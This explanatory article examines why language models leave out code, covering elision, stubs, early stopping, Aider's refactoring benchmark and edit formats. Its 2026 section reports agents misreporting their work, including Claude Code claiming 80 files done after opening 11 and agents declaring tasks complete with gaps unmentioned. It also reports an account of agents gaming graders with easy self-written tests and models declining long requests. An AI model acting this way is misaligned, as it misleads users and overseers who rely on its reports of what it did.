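# Testing Why Language Models Leave Out Code: Mechanical and Motivational Explanations

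## What lazy code output was, and two ways to explain it

"Lazy coding" is an informal name for a fault in the code that large language models write: the model returns part of what the user asked for and leaves a comment or an empty function where the rest should be. The name spread in late 2023, when users of ChatGPT and of GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI had brought out that November, complained about the fault in large numbers. A typical specimen appears in aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024), a post from the makers of Aider, an open-source program through which a language model edits the files of a software project:

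```
def some_complex_method(foo, bar):
    # ... implement method here ...
```

The first line names a function and its two inputs. The second is a comment, which Python ignores, so the function has no body, and the file will not run until somebody writes one.

Sweep, the maker of another coding assistant, ran into a different form of the problem. When GPT-4 had to rewrite a file of more than 50 lines to change it, it would eventually put "# Rest of the code" in place of existing lines. A person reading the answer in a chat window can see what the comment stands for and keep the old lines, but a program that overwrites the file with the answer deletes them.

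Elision is the general term for leaving out code that the user asked for. Aider calls the comment that fills the gap a lazy comment. A stub is a function that has a name but an empty or placeholder body. Ma and Liu (2025) use "laziness" more broadly in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, applying it to any answer that breaks off early or meets only part of a request. They found that models often left out required sections when the instructions had many parts.

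### The complaints of late 2023

*Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) described the complaints on 1 December 2023. The startup founder Matthew Wensing had asked for roughly 50 lines of code and received a few examples to use as a template for finishing the work without AI. When he asked for a list of upcoming calendar dates, the model first suggested a different tool. Two OpenAI employees publicly attributed at least some of the trouble to a known software bug. Matsakis also distinguished capability from behavior. The model could still do the work, since rephrasing the request was sometimes enough.

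A week later, on 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied to the complaints through the ChatGPT account on X. It wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". One user asked how the model could start to behave differently without an update.

The decline could date from the November update, with users taking weeks to notice it. GovTech's *Has ChatGPT been getting lazier?* quotes a follow-up in which OpenAI wrote that the model may have got worse on only a subset of prompts, and that such patterns can take a long time to notice. The text that ChatGPT sends to the model along with each request could also have changed while the model stayed the same. Or people could have begun to expect more and to use the model for a wider range of work, as another reply suggested. A decline could also happen without anyone planning it. *Sam Altman says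 ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style and in how often they refuse.

Matsakis also raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately shortening answers to save money and computing capacity, as the company had just paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. She found no evidence of this. In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to be less lazy. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported the opposite result on aider's own benchmark. On 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy.

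### How a model comes to write a comment in place of code

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few characters of code. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Where the body of a function should begin, the model assigns some probability to starting real code and some to starting a comment such as "implement method here". Anything that makes the comment more probable produces more lazy code, whether or not anything in the system resembles a wish to avoid work.

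Stopping works in much the same way, because the model can end an answer by producing an end token. The operator can also set a maximum number of tokens, and an answer that reaches it breaks off, often in the middle of a line. This looks quite different from a tidy comment in place of code. According to aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024), Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet easily wrote more good code than fits in one response of about 4,000 tokens, and it ran into the limit rather than abbreviating to stay under it.

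Training and prompting both shape the probabilities, but only training changes the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute predictions from a text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, forum discussions and pieces of code continue. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that its answers in a dialogue come closer to what they prefer. Prompting changes only the text that the model continues. That text usually includes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a company or developer puts before the user's message. It may set the tone, list the available tools or give today's date.

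Version names matter for the same reason. The January 2024 release, gpt-4-0125-preview, is a snapshot, which is a dated and fixed version of a model. OpenAI also introduced the name gpt-4-turbo-preview, which always points to the newest version, so a developer who uses that name can get a different model from one day to the next. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and settings. ChatGPT and Aider are both harnesses, and the same snapshot may behave differently in each. OpenAI's December 2023 statement was about the model and left open whether the system prompt or anything else in the harness had changed.

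### Mechanical and motivational explanations

People still repeat two ideas from the replies to OpenAI's post. One user wondered whether a model that knows the date does less in winter because people do. Another reported getting complete code by claiming to have no fingers. Both ideas treat the missing code as something like a worker slacking off, but there is a simpler possible explanation.

A mechanical explanation attributes missing code to length limits, settings, habitual patterns of text or the edit format (the layout in which a model must return its changes so that a program can apply them to a file). It does not involve reasons for working. For instance, programmers answering forum questions often shorten the code they post because the reader already has the rest, and a model that learned from such answers may shorten code because it learned that pattern, not to avoid effort.

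On a motivational explanation, a model's output depends on reasons to work or not to work. The model may have something like wants, and leave out code because long, tedious output runs against them. Or it may have learned from human writing how people with wants behave, and reproduce that behavior, including slacking off. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author who must work out the psychology of the characters in a story, and they treat the assistant that users talk to as one such character. They think it is sensible to speak of the character's goals even if one should not attribute goals to the model. An earlier paper, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), goes further and argues that a simulated character can appear to have goals to the extent that the role-play is convincing, but that it is a mistake to infer an entity behind it with its own agenda.

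The imitation version therefore needs no self-interest. A novelist can write a clerk who procrastinates and still deliver the book on time. People in the training text do more when somebody pays them, so a model that imitates them will write more complete code when promised a tip, even if it doesn't want money. The two versions also raise different concerns. A model with wants of its own might act on them in places where nobody is checking for missing code, whereas imitation should vary with the character and situation that the prompt sets up.

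Researchers have not settled which version fits current models. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behavior comes from the character or whether the underlying model also has some agency of its own. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, also raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less like personas. If so, the imitation account may fit GPT-4 Turbo better than it fits its successors.

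The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one condition and holds the others fixed. In the table, a placebo sentence is an irrelevant sentence of matched length, added to measure the effect of adding any sentence at all.

| What changes | Mechanical | Motivational: something like wants | Motivational: imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit format | Elision rises or falls with the format | Little change if the amount of work is the same | Change only if the format recalls a setting in which people take more or less care |
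| Output limit | More elision or cut-off text when room is short | Little change as long as the code fits | Shorter code when the prompt mentions a limit, whatever the real one is |
| Date | No more effect than a placebo sentence | No obvious reason for a change | Less code at times of year when people work less |
| Offered reward | No more effect than a placebo sentence | More code, if the model wants the reward and expects to get it | More code, even for a reward that nobody can pay |

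The date is the best test between the two motivational versions, because people, unlike programs, have winter holidays. An effect of the offered reward would count against a purely mechanical account, but it would not show which motivational version is right. The row on edit format is ambiguous, because a layout that resembles a formal patch might also lead the model to imitate a more careful programmer. A large effect of format therefore favors the mechanical account mainly when dates and rewards have little effect in the same test. A limit in the prompt is similarly ambiguous, because it also works as an instruction to be brief.

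Several of these explanations can be true together. A format may make lazy comments likely, and a prompt that suggests a tired or careless writer may add a few more. A single cause can also fit more than one description. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal says that human reviewers first rewarded long answers during training because these looked thorough. He says developers then pushed models to be concise because long answers cost more, and where they pushed too hard, the models began to do less than users asked. This is a mechanical explanation based on a learned habit. In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes much the same economic pressure as giving models implicit goals that conflict with the user's instructions. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing whether the output responds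 to reasons, which the date and the reward are meant to test.

### Missing code in 2026

By 2026, much programming with AI had moved from chat windows to agents, which are models that open files, edit them and run tests using tools provided by a harness. An agent can change a few lines in place and rarely has to retype a whole file, so there is less need for placeholders like "# Rest of the code". The more common faults now are leaving stubs and stopping before the task is finished.

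*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has a separate label for agents that leave a required function unfinished. The label covers errors with the message "not implemented" and lines such as `return None # TODO`. It does not automatically cover a function that always returns the same value, since the programmer may have intended this. Weak models often write stubs. In *Decalage* (2026), a study of small language models, more than a quarter of the generated functions were stubs, and 18.2% of all functions had empty bodies. Stronger models also leave work out. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten models through chains of requests on the same codebase and found that one failure in seven left part of the specification unimplemented. The share ranged from 8% for GPT-6.1 to 21% for Claude Opus 4.8.

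When a model stops early, nothing in the code shows it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 uses "laziness" to describe models stopping work prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. Nolan relates a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user gave the agent Claude Code 80 files to check and repair, and it reported all 80 done after opening 11. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), agents had to translate whole programs. For one task manager with more than 52 commands, they typically implemented 10 to 12 and then ended the session.

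How a session ends can depend on the harness. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measured how often agents declared a task finished within 100 turns and how often they never declared it finished. Qwen3-Thinking declared 49.0% of tasks finished within 100 turns. GPT-5 never declared 84.5% of tasks finished, a figure that includes sessions in which it stopped to wait for a user's answer. Such waiting is a mismatch between the model's habits and a test with no user present, and is weak evidence about effort.

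*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on early stopping. It tested nine frontier models on 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of steps with hours allowed for every step. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time budget. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and mentioned no gap, and in only 3% did it cite the time budget as a reason for stopping.

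Sessions that passed were about as short as sessions that failed on the same step with the same model, so short sessions alone don't show shirking. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents stop when they judge the work complete, and that they often judge wrongly. Such a mistake is a failure of ability, which neither a mechanical nor a motivational account of withheld work needs to explain. But it doesn't account for another 26% of failed steps, in which the agent listed specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

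In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu draws on experience training such agents to suggest a motivational explanation. In this account, the agent guesses which tests an evaluator will run, writes a few easy tests of its own, and ends the task as soon as they pass. It aims for a grader's approval and does only what that seems to require, though Fu concedes that the cause is still unclear. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested eight models on repair tasks with deliberate obstacles. The agents kept working after gathering enough evidence that they could not proceed, which fits badly with a simple preference for less work.

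## How to count missing code

An investigator has to measure how much code a model leaves out before explaining why. Complaints are a poor basis for this because people post failures but seldom successes, and for most requests nobody knows in advance how long a complete answer should be. In December 2023 Paul Gauthier, the creator of Aider, got around the second problem by asking the model to move a piece of code from one place in a file to another. The complete code already existed, so if the moved version was shorter than the original, the model had left some out.

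### Aider's refactoring benchmark

Gauthier already had a benchmark of 133 short Python exercises from Exercism, a website for practicing programming. Most need only a few dozen lines of code, and according to Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, GPT-4 Turbo typically left out code on just two or three. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, so he looked for refactoring jobs in large files.

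He found them with a script that searched nine popular open-source Python repositories. The script used Python's `ast` module to turn source code into an abstract syntax tree, which represents each element of the code's grammatical structure as a node. For the line `total = price * 2`, the tree starts with an assignment node, which branches into the name `total` and a multiplication. The multiplication branches into the name `price` and the number 2. That makes five nodes, not counting a few bookkeeping nodes that Python adds.

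The script searched for methods, which are functions that belong to a class (a bundle of data and the functions that work on it). A suitable method had 100 to 250 or more nodes, belonged to a class with at least twice as much code as the method, and did not use `self`, the name through which a Python method refers to its object. A method without `self` works equally well outside its class, so the model can move it by cutting and pasting, without any design skill. The search produced 89 files, and each became one task.

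One task concerns `_set_csrf_cookie`, a method in a class called `CsrfViewMiddleware`. The prompt asks the model to turn the method into a stand-alone function with the same name at the top level of the file, and to change any calls to `self._set_csrf_cookie` so that they use the new function. A test program then makes four checks:

1. The file must still be valid Python.
2. The function must exist at the top level.
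3. The function must have approximately as many nodes as the original method.
4. The class must still exist, and it must have shrunk by about the number of nodes in the method.

The third check catches elision because a comment adds no nodes to the tree, even if it replaces forty lines of code. Suppose the method has 150 nodes and the whole class has 600. The checks would then treat possible answers as follows.

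| What the model returns | Nodes in new function | Nodes left in class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete method, moved | 150 | 450 | Pass |
| The function's first line and a lazy comment | None, since the file does not parse | None | Fails check 1 |
| The first line, a lazy comment and `pass` | About 5 | 450 | Fails check 3 |
| A third of the body, then "rest of the method" in a comment | About 50 | 450 | Fails check 3 |
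| The complete method, with the original left in place | 150 | 600 | Fails check 4 |
| The complete method, with other methods in the class cut to a comment | 150 | 200 | Fails check 4 |
| The complete method with one wrong value | 150 | 450 | Pass |
| The complete method, with the old calls unchanged | 150 | 450 | Pass |

The second row fails immediately because the function has no body. Adding `pass`, a statement that does nothing, lets the file parse but leaves the function far too small. The last two answers pass even though they are wrong. In the final one, the program would crash when it reached an old call to a method that no longer exists.

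Gauthier calls this "not a rigorous test" of whether the refactoring is correct. He describes it as a basic check that the model cut and pasted the code without replacing any of it with comments, and he found that the results correlated well with other signs of laziness, such as new comments containing an ellipsis. The wrong value in the table hardly matters for counting missing code. The tolerance in the third check matters a little more, because the check could miss the loss of a line or two from a long method.

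### What the score mixes together

A model can also fail a task without leaving anything out, if Aider cannot apply its edits. When Gauthier built the benchmark, Aider already used SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, in which the model quotes the old lines and then gives the new ones. He was adding a second format, the unified diff, which marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. Both formats require the model to reproduce the old lines closely enough for Aider to find them in the file. If the model omits a comment or a blank line when quoting the code to be deleted, Aider may be unable to apply the edit, even if the new code is complete.

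Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, which covers the older Exercism tasks, describes the same difficulty. To pass, a model has to write the right code and package it correctly. The two steps also affect each other, since complex formats often led GPT models to write worse code and make more formatting errors.

In Gauthier's first results, most of the failed tasks had no lazy comments. With SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, the November 2023 snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview scored 20%, failing about 71 of the 89 tasks. It wrote lazy comments on 12 tasks, so even if it failed all 12, about 59 other tasks failed without one. Some of those may have had code missing in other ways, such as a body cut to a few lines without a comment marking the gap. But a format that makes edits easier to apply could raise the score a good deal without changing how much code the model leaves out. Aider's judgment that the January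 2024 snapshot was lazier rested on this kind of score, which doesn't separate missing code from other causes of failure.

A model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, also affects its score. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, and 28% of the files were too large for it. Aider therefore puts the highest score this model could have reached at 72%, however thorough it was.

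Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard* reports the percentage of tasks completed correctly separately from the percentage in which the model used the correct edit format. gpt-4-1106-preview completed 50.6% of tasks (45) and used the correct format in 39.3% (35). A model can complete more tasks than it formats correctly because Aider sends back any edit that does not apply and asks for a corrected version. At least ten of the 45 completed tasks must have involved such a recovery.

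Two other models on the leaderboard, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the August 2024 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o, both completed 49.4% of the tasks, but Gemini used the correct format on 7.9% and GPT-4o on 89.9%. Gemini must have completed at least 37 tasks despite formatting errors, while GPT-4o must have failed at least 36 tasks that it formatted correctly. Missing code is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o's failures than for Gemini's, but readers can't check this because the leaderboard doesn't give the number of lazy comments for either model.

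Formatting trouble also grows with the size of the job. With unified diffs, gpt-4-1106-preview used the correct format 92.5% of the time on the short exercises in Aider's *Code editing leaderboard*, but only 39.3% of the time on the refactoring tasks. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 100% to 29.2% between the two benchmarks. Both models could use the correct formats but had difficulty keeping to them over long stretches of code, where elision is also most common. Recording only passes and failures therefore makes the two problems hard to separate. It is better to save every raw answer and log separately whether the edit applied at the first attempt, whether the file parsed, and how many nodes the new function had.

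The 50.6% on the leaderboard is also lower than the 61% that Gauthier published in December 2023 for the same snapshot with the same edit format. The difference is nine tasks, and neither the original post nor the leaderboard explains it. Aider's prompts or the code that applies the edits may have changed between the two runs. Some of the gap could also be due to chance. If every task were an independent draw with a 56% probability of success, two runs of 89 tasks would differ by nine or more about one time in five. Real runs should vary less than that, because some tasks are consistently easy and others consistently hard. Either way, a ten-point difference between scores from separate runs is weak evidence that one model is lazier than another. A comparison needs the same version of the harness for both models and preferably several runs of each.

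The benchmark has little left to measure in strong models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 92.1% of the tasks, all but seven, and Gauthier last updated the leaderboard on 12 April 2025. Later refactoring tests are much harder. *CodeTaste*, by Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, found that agents can carry out a well-specified refactoring but struggle to discover the refactorings that human programmers chose. When given only a general area to improve, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% on agreement with the human choices, and 15.1% with a separate planning stage. Scale Labs built another test from ten production repositories in six programming languages, on which the top models scored well under 50%. Both results are weak evidence about elision, since a model can fail these tests by making a poor design decision and implementing it in full. Gauthier's approach is still useful for measuring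 missing code in a current model, but it needs longer methods or larger batches of them.

### Counting lazy comments and stubs

A more direct method is to search the model's answer for lazy comments. A program can count comments that contain an ellipsis or a phrase like "rest of the code", ignoring those that were already in the file. This count doesn't depend on whether the edit applied, so it suits comparisons between edit formats better than the overall score does. It misses any gap that the model marks in another way or doesn't mark at all. Python programmers, for instance, sometimes use three dots as a placeholder for a function's body. The dots are a valid statement, not a comment, so the search would miss them. The count also gives the same weight to a comment that replaces two lines and one that replaces two hundred.

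Stub detection looks at what a function does contain. The most detailed rules come from Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, the November 2026 study of small language models. Four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters wrote C++ functions from 166 sections of public requirements documents, and a program removed the comments from each body and sorted the functions into five classes:

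- *empty*, with no statements at all
- *output or trivial only*, for bodies that just print something, return a constant or declare variables
- *placeholder*, for wording such as "in a real implementation", "simulate" or "TODO"
- *minimal*, with a few statements and no branches or loops
- *logic*, with branches or loops, or at least three substantial statements

The first three classes count as stubs.

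Every model worked through the requirements twice, under system prompts that differed only in their opening. One asked for C++ code and the other for secure, robust and defensive C++ code, with instructions to validate input and handle memory safely. Asking for more careful code did not lower the stub rate, which was 27.8% under the general prompt and 28.5% under the security prompt, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely. The security prompt did make the models write much more about validation in their explanations before the functions. The type of stub changed in one model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Under the security prompt, it left fewer bodies empty and wrote more placeholders, which rose from 4.8% of functions to 9.9%.

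Two annotators checked the rules by hand on 100 functions. The rules had marked 60 as stubs, but one annotator accepted about 39 of those and the other about 49, so the rules count too many. The rules missed few stubs, catching 91% of those the first annotator identified and 86% of those the second did. The annotators also disagreed with each other, identifying 43 and 57 stubs in total. The check used equal numbers from all five classes, whereas empty bodies make up about two thirds of the stubs in the full data. If people seldom dispute that an empty body is a stub, the published rates are probably inflated less than the check suggests.

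A stub also doesn't show why the code is missing. Mahmud and colleagues think their models couldn't write the missing code because requirements documents leave out the data structures and interfaces that a programmer would need, so the models used placeholders instead. But when the researchers sent back compiler errors and asked again for the missing bodies, the share of functions that were stubs or absent fell from 28.1% to 16.5% over two rounds in three of the models under the general prompt. The models could therefore write at least some of those functions. The second attempts also used a slightly more random sampling setting, so the request alone may not explain all of the improvement.

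The June 2026 study *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* used another language model to identify missing code. Agents had to fill in functions whose bodies the researchers had removed. DeepSeek-V4 Pro then compared the result with the human original and chose one of ten labels. The label INCOMPLETE applies if even one function is unfinished. It covers "not implemented" errors, lines such as `return None # TODO`, empty bodies such as `pass` in Python or `{}` in Java, and the standard markers for unfinished functions in several languages, such as `todo!()` in Rust. INCOMPLETE takes priority over the other nine labels, so a function that is unfinished and also handles errors differently from the original counts as unfinished.

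Some functions would count as missing code under one study's rules but not the other's. One of the small models, asked for a function to check whether a website's HTML content is valid, wrote a body containing only comments and `return true`. The C++ rules count any body that only returns a constant as a stub. The INCOMPLETE rules count this function only if it also has a placeholder comment or similar wording. The C++ rule will wrongly flag some correct one-line functions, and the INCOMPLETE rule will miss a fake one without such wording. Stub rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even before accounting for differences in models and tasks.

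The samples also differ. The maintainability study kept only agent code that passed the project's existing tests, so an unfinished function could reach the judge only if those tests did not exercise it. That suits a study of hidden differences between agent and human code, but the stub rate in such a sample would greatly underestimate how often agents leave functions unfinished.

### Why length is a poor substitute

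The easiest measure is the length of the answer in characters, words or tokens. It needs no parser or rules, and leaving out half a file does shorten the answer. But length changes for many other reasons, such as when a model adds an explanation, writes longer comments, or replaces five repeated lines with a loop. It also depends on the edit format. Aider shows two diffs that rename the same variable in a five-line function without omitting any code. One marks only the changed lines and takes eight lines, while the other replaces the whole function and takes ten.

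Length is a more sensible measure when the user has asked for a particular length. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on writing tasks with targets from 16 to 8,192 words (characters, in Chinese). Deviation, *d*, is the actual length minus the target, divided by the target. When the task called for an exact length, an answer scored 100 × e^(5*d*) if it was too short and 100 × e^(−2*d*) if it was too long. An answer at half the requested length scores about 8, and one 50% too long scores about 37. Short answers lose more points because a reader can cut surplus text but can't supply what is missing. Aider's benchmark has the same kind of target, since the original method fixes the number of nodes, but an ordinary request for a program doesn't.

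Even when a prompt sets a target length, the length of a short answer doesn't show why it is short. Zhang and colleagues looked for what they call lazy strategies, in which a model declines the task or delivers only part of it. They searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". An answer with one of these phrases counted as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words, and otherwise as a refusal with an attempt. Such answers made up a negligible share for targets up to 1,024 words and more than 10% on average at 8,192. For OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, the share at 8,192 words was close to half.

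An average length can hide refusals, as the results for o3-mini show. When asked in English for 4,096 words, it overshot by an average of 4%. When asked for 8,192, it fell short by 80%, so the larger request produced less than half as much text. A model that had only reached the limit of its ability would be expected to write at least as much as before. Most of o3-mini's lazy answers were direct refusals, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training inadvertently taught OpenAI's models to decline requests for very long texts.

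Their keyword search can miscount a complete answer as a refusal with an attempt, because some of the tasks were stories and a character in a long story may well say "I'm sorry". This risk increases with the length of the text, and so does the reported rate. Direct refusals are under 100 words, so they are much safer to count. The search also finds only answers in which the model acknowledges a shortfall. In code, a lazy comment is one such acknowledgement, but the search would miss a function that returns a constant with no comment to mark it as incomplete.

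Ma and Liu's study of prose answers had several of these problems. They ran each model in two ways. In the first, they gave it only the question and set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable token. In the second, they also told it to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible, and set the temperature to about 0.7, so the software sometimes picked less probable tokens. Asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words the first way and 988 the second.

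The experiment can't establish that the model had been holding back and that the instruction made it work harder, because the instruction and the temperature changed together. Ma and Liu raised the temperature because they thought the model might stay brief without more randomness, so they had reason to expect that change to have an effect. Separating the two effects would take four conditions: neither change, the instruction alone, the higher temperature alone, and both.

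Their word counts are also a poor guide to completeness. Asked for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, GPT-4o wrote 299 words in the first condition and 269 in the second, where it was told to be exhaustive. The 299-word answer covered five challenges but scored 0.90 out of 1 for coverage, because the score depended mainly on whether expected concepts appeared in the text, not on how many items the model listed. The published table gives word counts but no coverage scores for the second condition. The 988-word essay was about three times as long as the other, but the table doesn't show how much more of the subject it covered.

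## Changing the format in which the model returns its edits

The most direct test for a mechanical cause is to keep the model and the tasks the same and change only the edit format. If the model then leaves out less code, the old format was responsible for at least some of the gaps. Gauthier made this comparison in December 2023 with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks and unified diffs. Suppose a small program prints "Hello!" and the user wants it to print "Goodbye!". As a SEARCH/REPLACE block, the edit looks like this:

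```
greeting.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
def main(args):
    # show a greeting
    print("Hello!")
    return
=======
def main(args):
    # show a greeting
    print("Goodbye!")
    return
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Aider searches the file for the lines above the row of equals signs and puts the lines below it in their place. This is the same edit as a unified diff, in the version that Aider uses:

```
--- a/greeting.py
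+++ b/greeting.py
@@ ... @@
 def main(args):
     # show a greeting
-    print("Hello!")
+    print("Goodbye!")
     return
```

The row with the `@@` signs opens a hunk, which is one stretch of the file to change. Git puts line numbers in that row, but Aider tells the model to leave them out because GPT models handle line numbers badly. Aider then searches the file for the hunk's lines that start with a space or a minus, and replaces them with the lines that start with a space or a plus. Both formats therefore lead to the same operation on the file and differ mainly in what the model has to write.

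### The December 2023 experiment

Gauthier ran both formats on the 89 refactoring tasks, in which the model has to move a long method out of its class. He published results for two models. Aider's refactoring leaderboard later included a pair of scores for OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09.

| Model | Score with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks | Score with unified diffs | Tasks with lazy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
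| gpt-4-1106-preview | 20% | 61% | 12 with blocks, 4 with diffs |
| gpt-4-0613 (the June 2023 GPT-4) | 26% | 59% | Not published |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 21.4% | 34.1% | Not published |

The November 2023 snapshot passed about 18 tasks with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks and about 54 with unified diffs, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The June model gained almost as much, even though its small context window capped its score at 72%. On the 64 or so files that fit in the window, its success rate rose from about 36% to about 82%. The complaints of late 2023 were mostly about GPT-4 Turbo, so the older model's large gain suggests that unified diffs helped with something besides Turbo's laziness.

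The April 2024 snapshot gained much less, going from about 19 tasks to about 30. The share of tasks in which it used the correct format rose more steeply, from 6.8% to 30.7%. Selection may partly explain the smaller gain. In December, Gauthier had also tried function calls, formats with line numbers, other diff-like formats and many variations on the existing blocks, and unified diffs scored best. The format that scores best among many has usually had some luck on the tasks used to compare them, so its score tends to fall in later runs. The leaderboard's lower score for the November snapshot, 50.6%, fits this pattern, but it would still be a gain of 27 tasks over the December baseline.

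### How much of the gain comes from fewer lazy comments

Aider bases its claim that unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo three times less lazy on a fall in the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to 4. Over the same change, passes rose by about 36. If all 8 tasks that lost their lazy comments passed as a result, they would account for 22% of the gain, leaving 28 passes to explain. Even if all 12 tasks with lazy comments failed under the old format and the 4 remaining ones passed under the new format, at least 24 of the 36 extra passes would have to come from a fall in failures without lazy comments.

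The model may have left out some code without a comment marking the gap, but missing code could explain the whole gain only if the comment count missed at least 24 tasks under SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, twice as many as it found. More likely, the model wrote the whole method in many of these tasks and Aider could not apply the edit.

The fall from 12 to 4 is also uncertain because the numbers are small. If the two runs are treated as independent samples of 89 tasks, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the format makes no difference. But both runs used the same tasks, so a paired test would be better. It would use only the tasks where the model wrote a lazy comment with one format and not the other. Aider published only totals, so the number of such tasks is unknown, but it must lie within the range below.

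| Tasks with lazy comments in both formats | Only with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks | Only with unified diffs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |

Some tasks probably lead to lazy comments in any format because their methods are unusually long, so the top row is the least plausible. The evidence that unified diffs reduced lazy comments is therefore moderate, and much weaker than the evidence that they raised the score.

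Running each format only once adds to the uncertainty. In earlier tests, Aider found that OpenAI's models gave several different answers to an identical request even at temperature 0, and that for some exercises only some of those answers passed. Ten runs with GPT-3.5 produced similar overall scores, but a count as low as 4 can easily double by chance.

Retries could also distort the comparison. When an edit fails, Aider prompts the model for a corrected one, and the new answer may also contain lazy comments. If the count covers every answer in a task, a format that fails more often will produce more lazy comments, even if the model is equally likely to write one in each answer.

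### Why unified diffs might help

Gauthier thinks a model is less likely to leave informal instructions in comments when it writes a diff, because diffs are usually read by `patch`, a program that is strict about what it accepts. This is close to the imitation version of the motivational explanation, since the model would be copying the care people take when a machine will reject their mistakes. It fits less well with the idea that the model simply wants to do less, because both formats require moving the same amount of code.

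If lazy comments depend on the intended reader, other formats meant for programs should also reduce them. One such format is a function call, in which the model returns its edit as JSON, a structured data format. Gauthier tried function calls with GPT-4 Turbo, and the model edited code worse than it did in plain text. This is only weak evidence against his explanation, because code inside JSON needs extra backslashes that the models often got wrong, and he published no lazy-comment counts for function calls. SEARCH/REPLACE blocks are also meant for a program, though they may look more like something a person would post in a chat.

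Familiarity with the format could produce the same effect mechanically, without the model imagining a reader. Git outputs unified diffs by default, so GPT-4 Turbo had probably seen many of them in training. Git computes each diff from two complete versions of a file, so comments that stand in for missing code should be rarer in the added lines than in code posted on forums. A model that follows the usual patterns of each kind of text would then write fewer of these lazy comments in a diff.

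Some evidence suggests that training on a format affects scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports results on Aider's polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages. GPT-4o scored 30.7% when it rewrote whole files and 18.2% when it used SEARCH/REPLACE blocks. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had specifically trained to follow diff formats, scored 51.6% with whole files and 52.9% with blocks. GPT-4.1 therefore did no worse with blocks, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the scores don't measure how often either model left out code.

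A third possibility is that unified diffs require less repetition, so the model has less to leave out. In the greeting example, the SEARCH/REPLACE block contains eight lines of code and the diff only five, because each unchanged line appears once in the diff. But to move a method, the model has to delete it in one place and add it in another, so it must write the whole method twice in either format.

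Later measurements also give little support to this idea. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Code Editing*, ran the model DeepSeek-V3 on an Aider benchmark. It used 352,500 tokens with search/replace edits, 357,100 when it rewrote whole files and 381,200 with unified diffs. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) counted the tokens in correct edits without asking a model to write them. Unified diffs took 42% more tokens than the paper's own format, while search/replace edits took about as many as that format on two of three sets of files. These diffs included line numbers, which Aider leaves out, but omitting them would reverse the result only if they made up a large part of the text.

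More forgiving patching is the best-supported explanation for the higher score. Aider can recognize a new line when the model has forgotten its plus sign, match code that the model has shifted to the left, and split a large hunk into smaller ones that it applies separately. When Gauthier disabled this flexible patching, editing errors rose ninefold on the older Exercism exercises. An editing error here is a diff that does not apply, or that applies wrongly and produces invalid code. Patching happens after the model has written its answer, so it can't restore code that the model left out. It could reduce lazy comments only by making retries less common.

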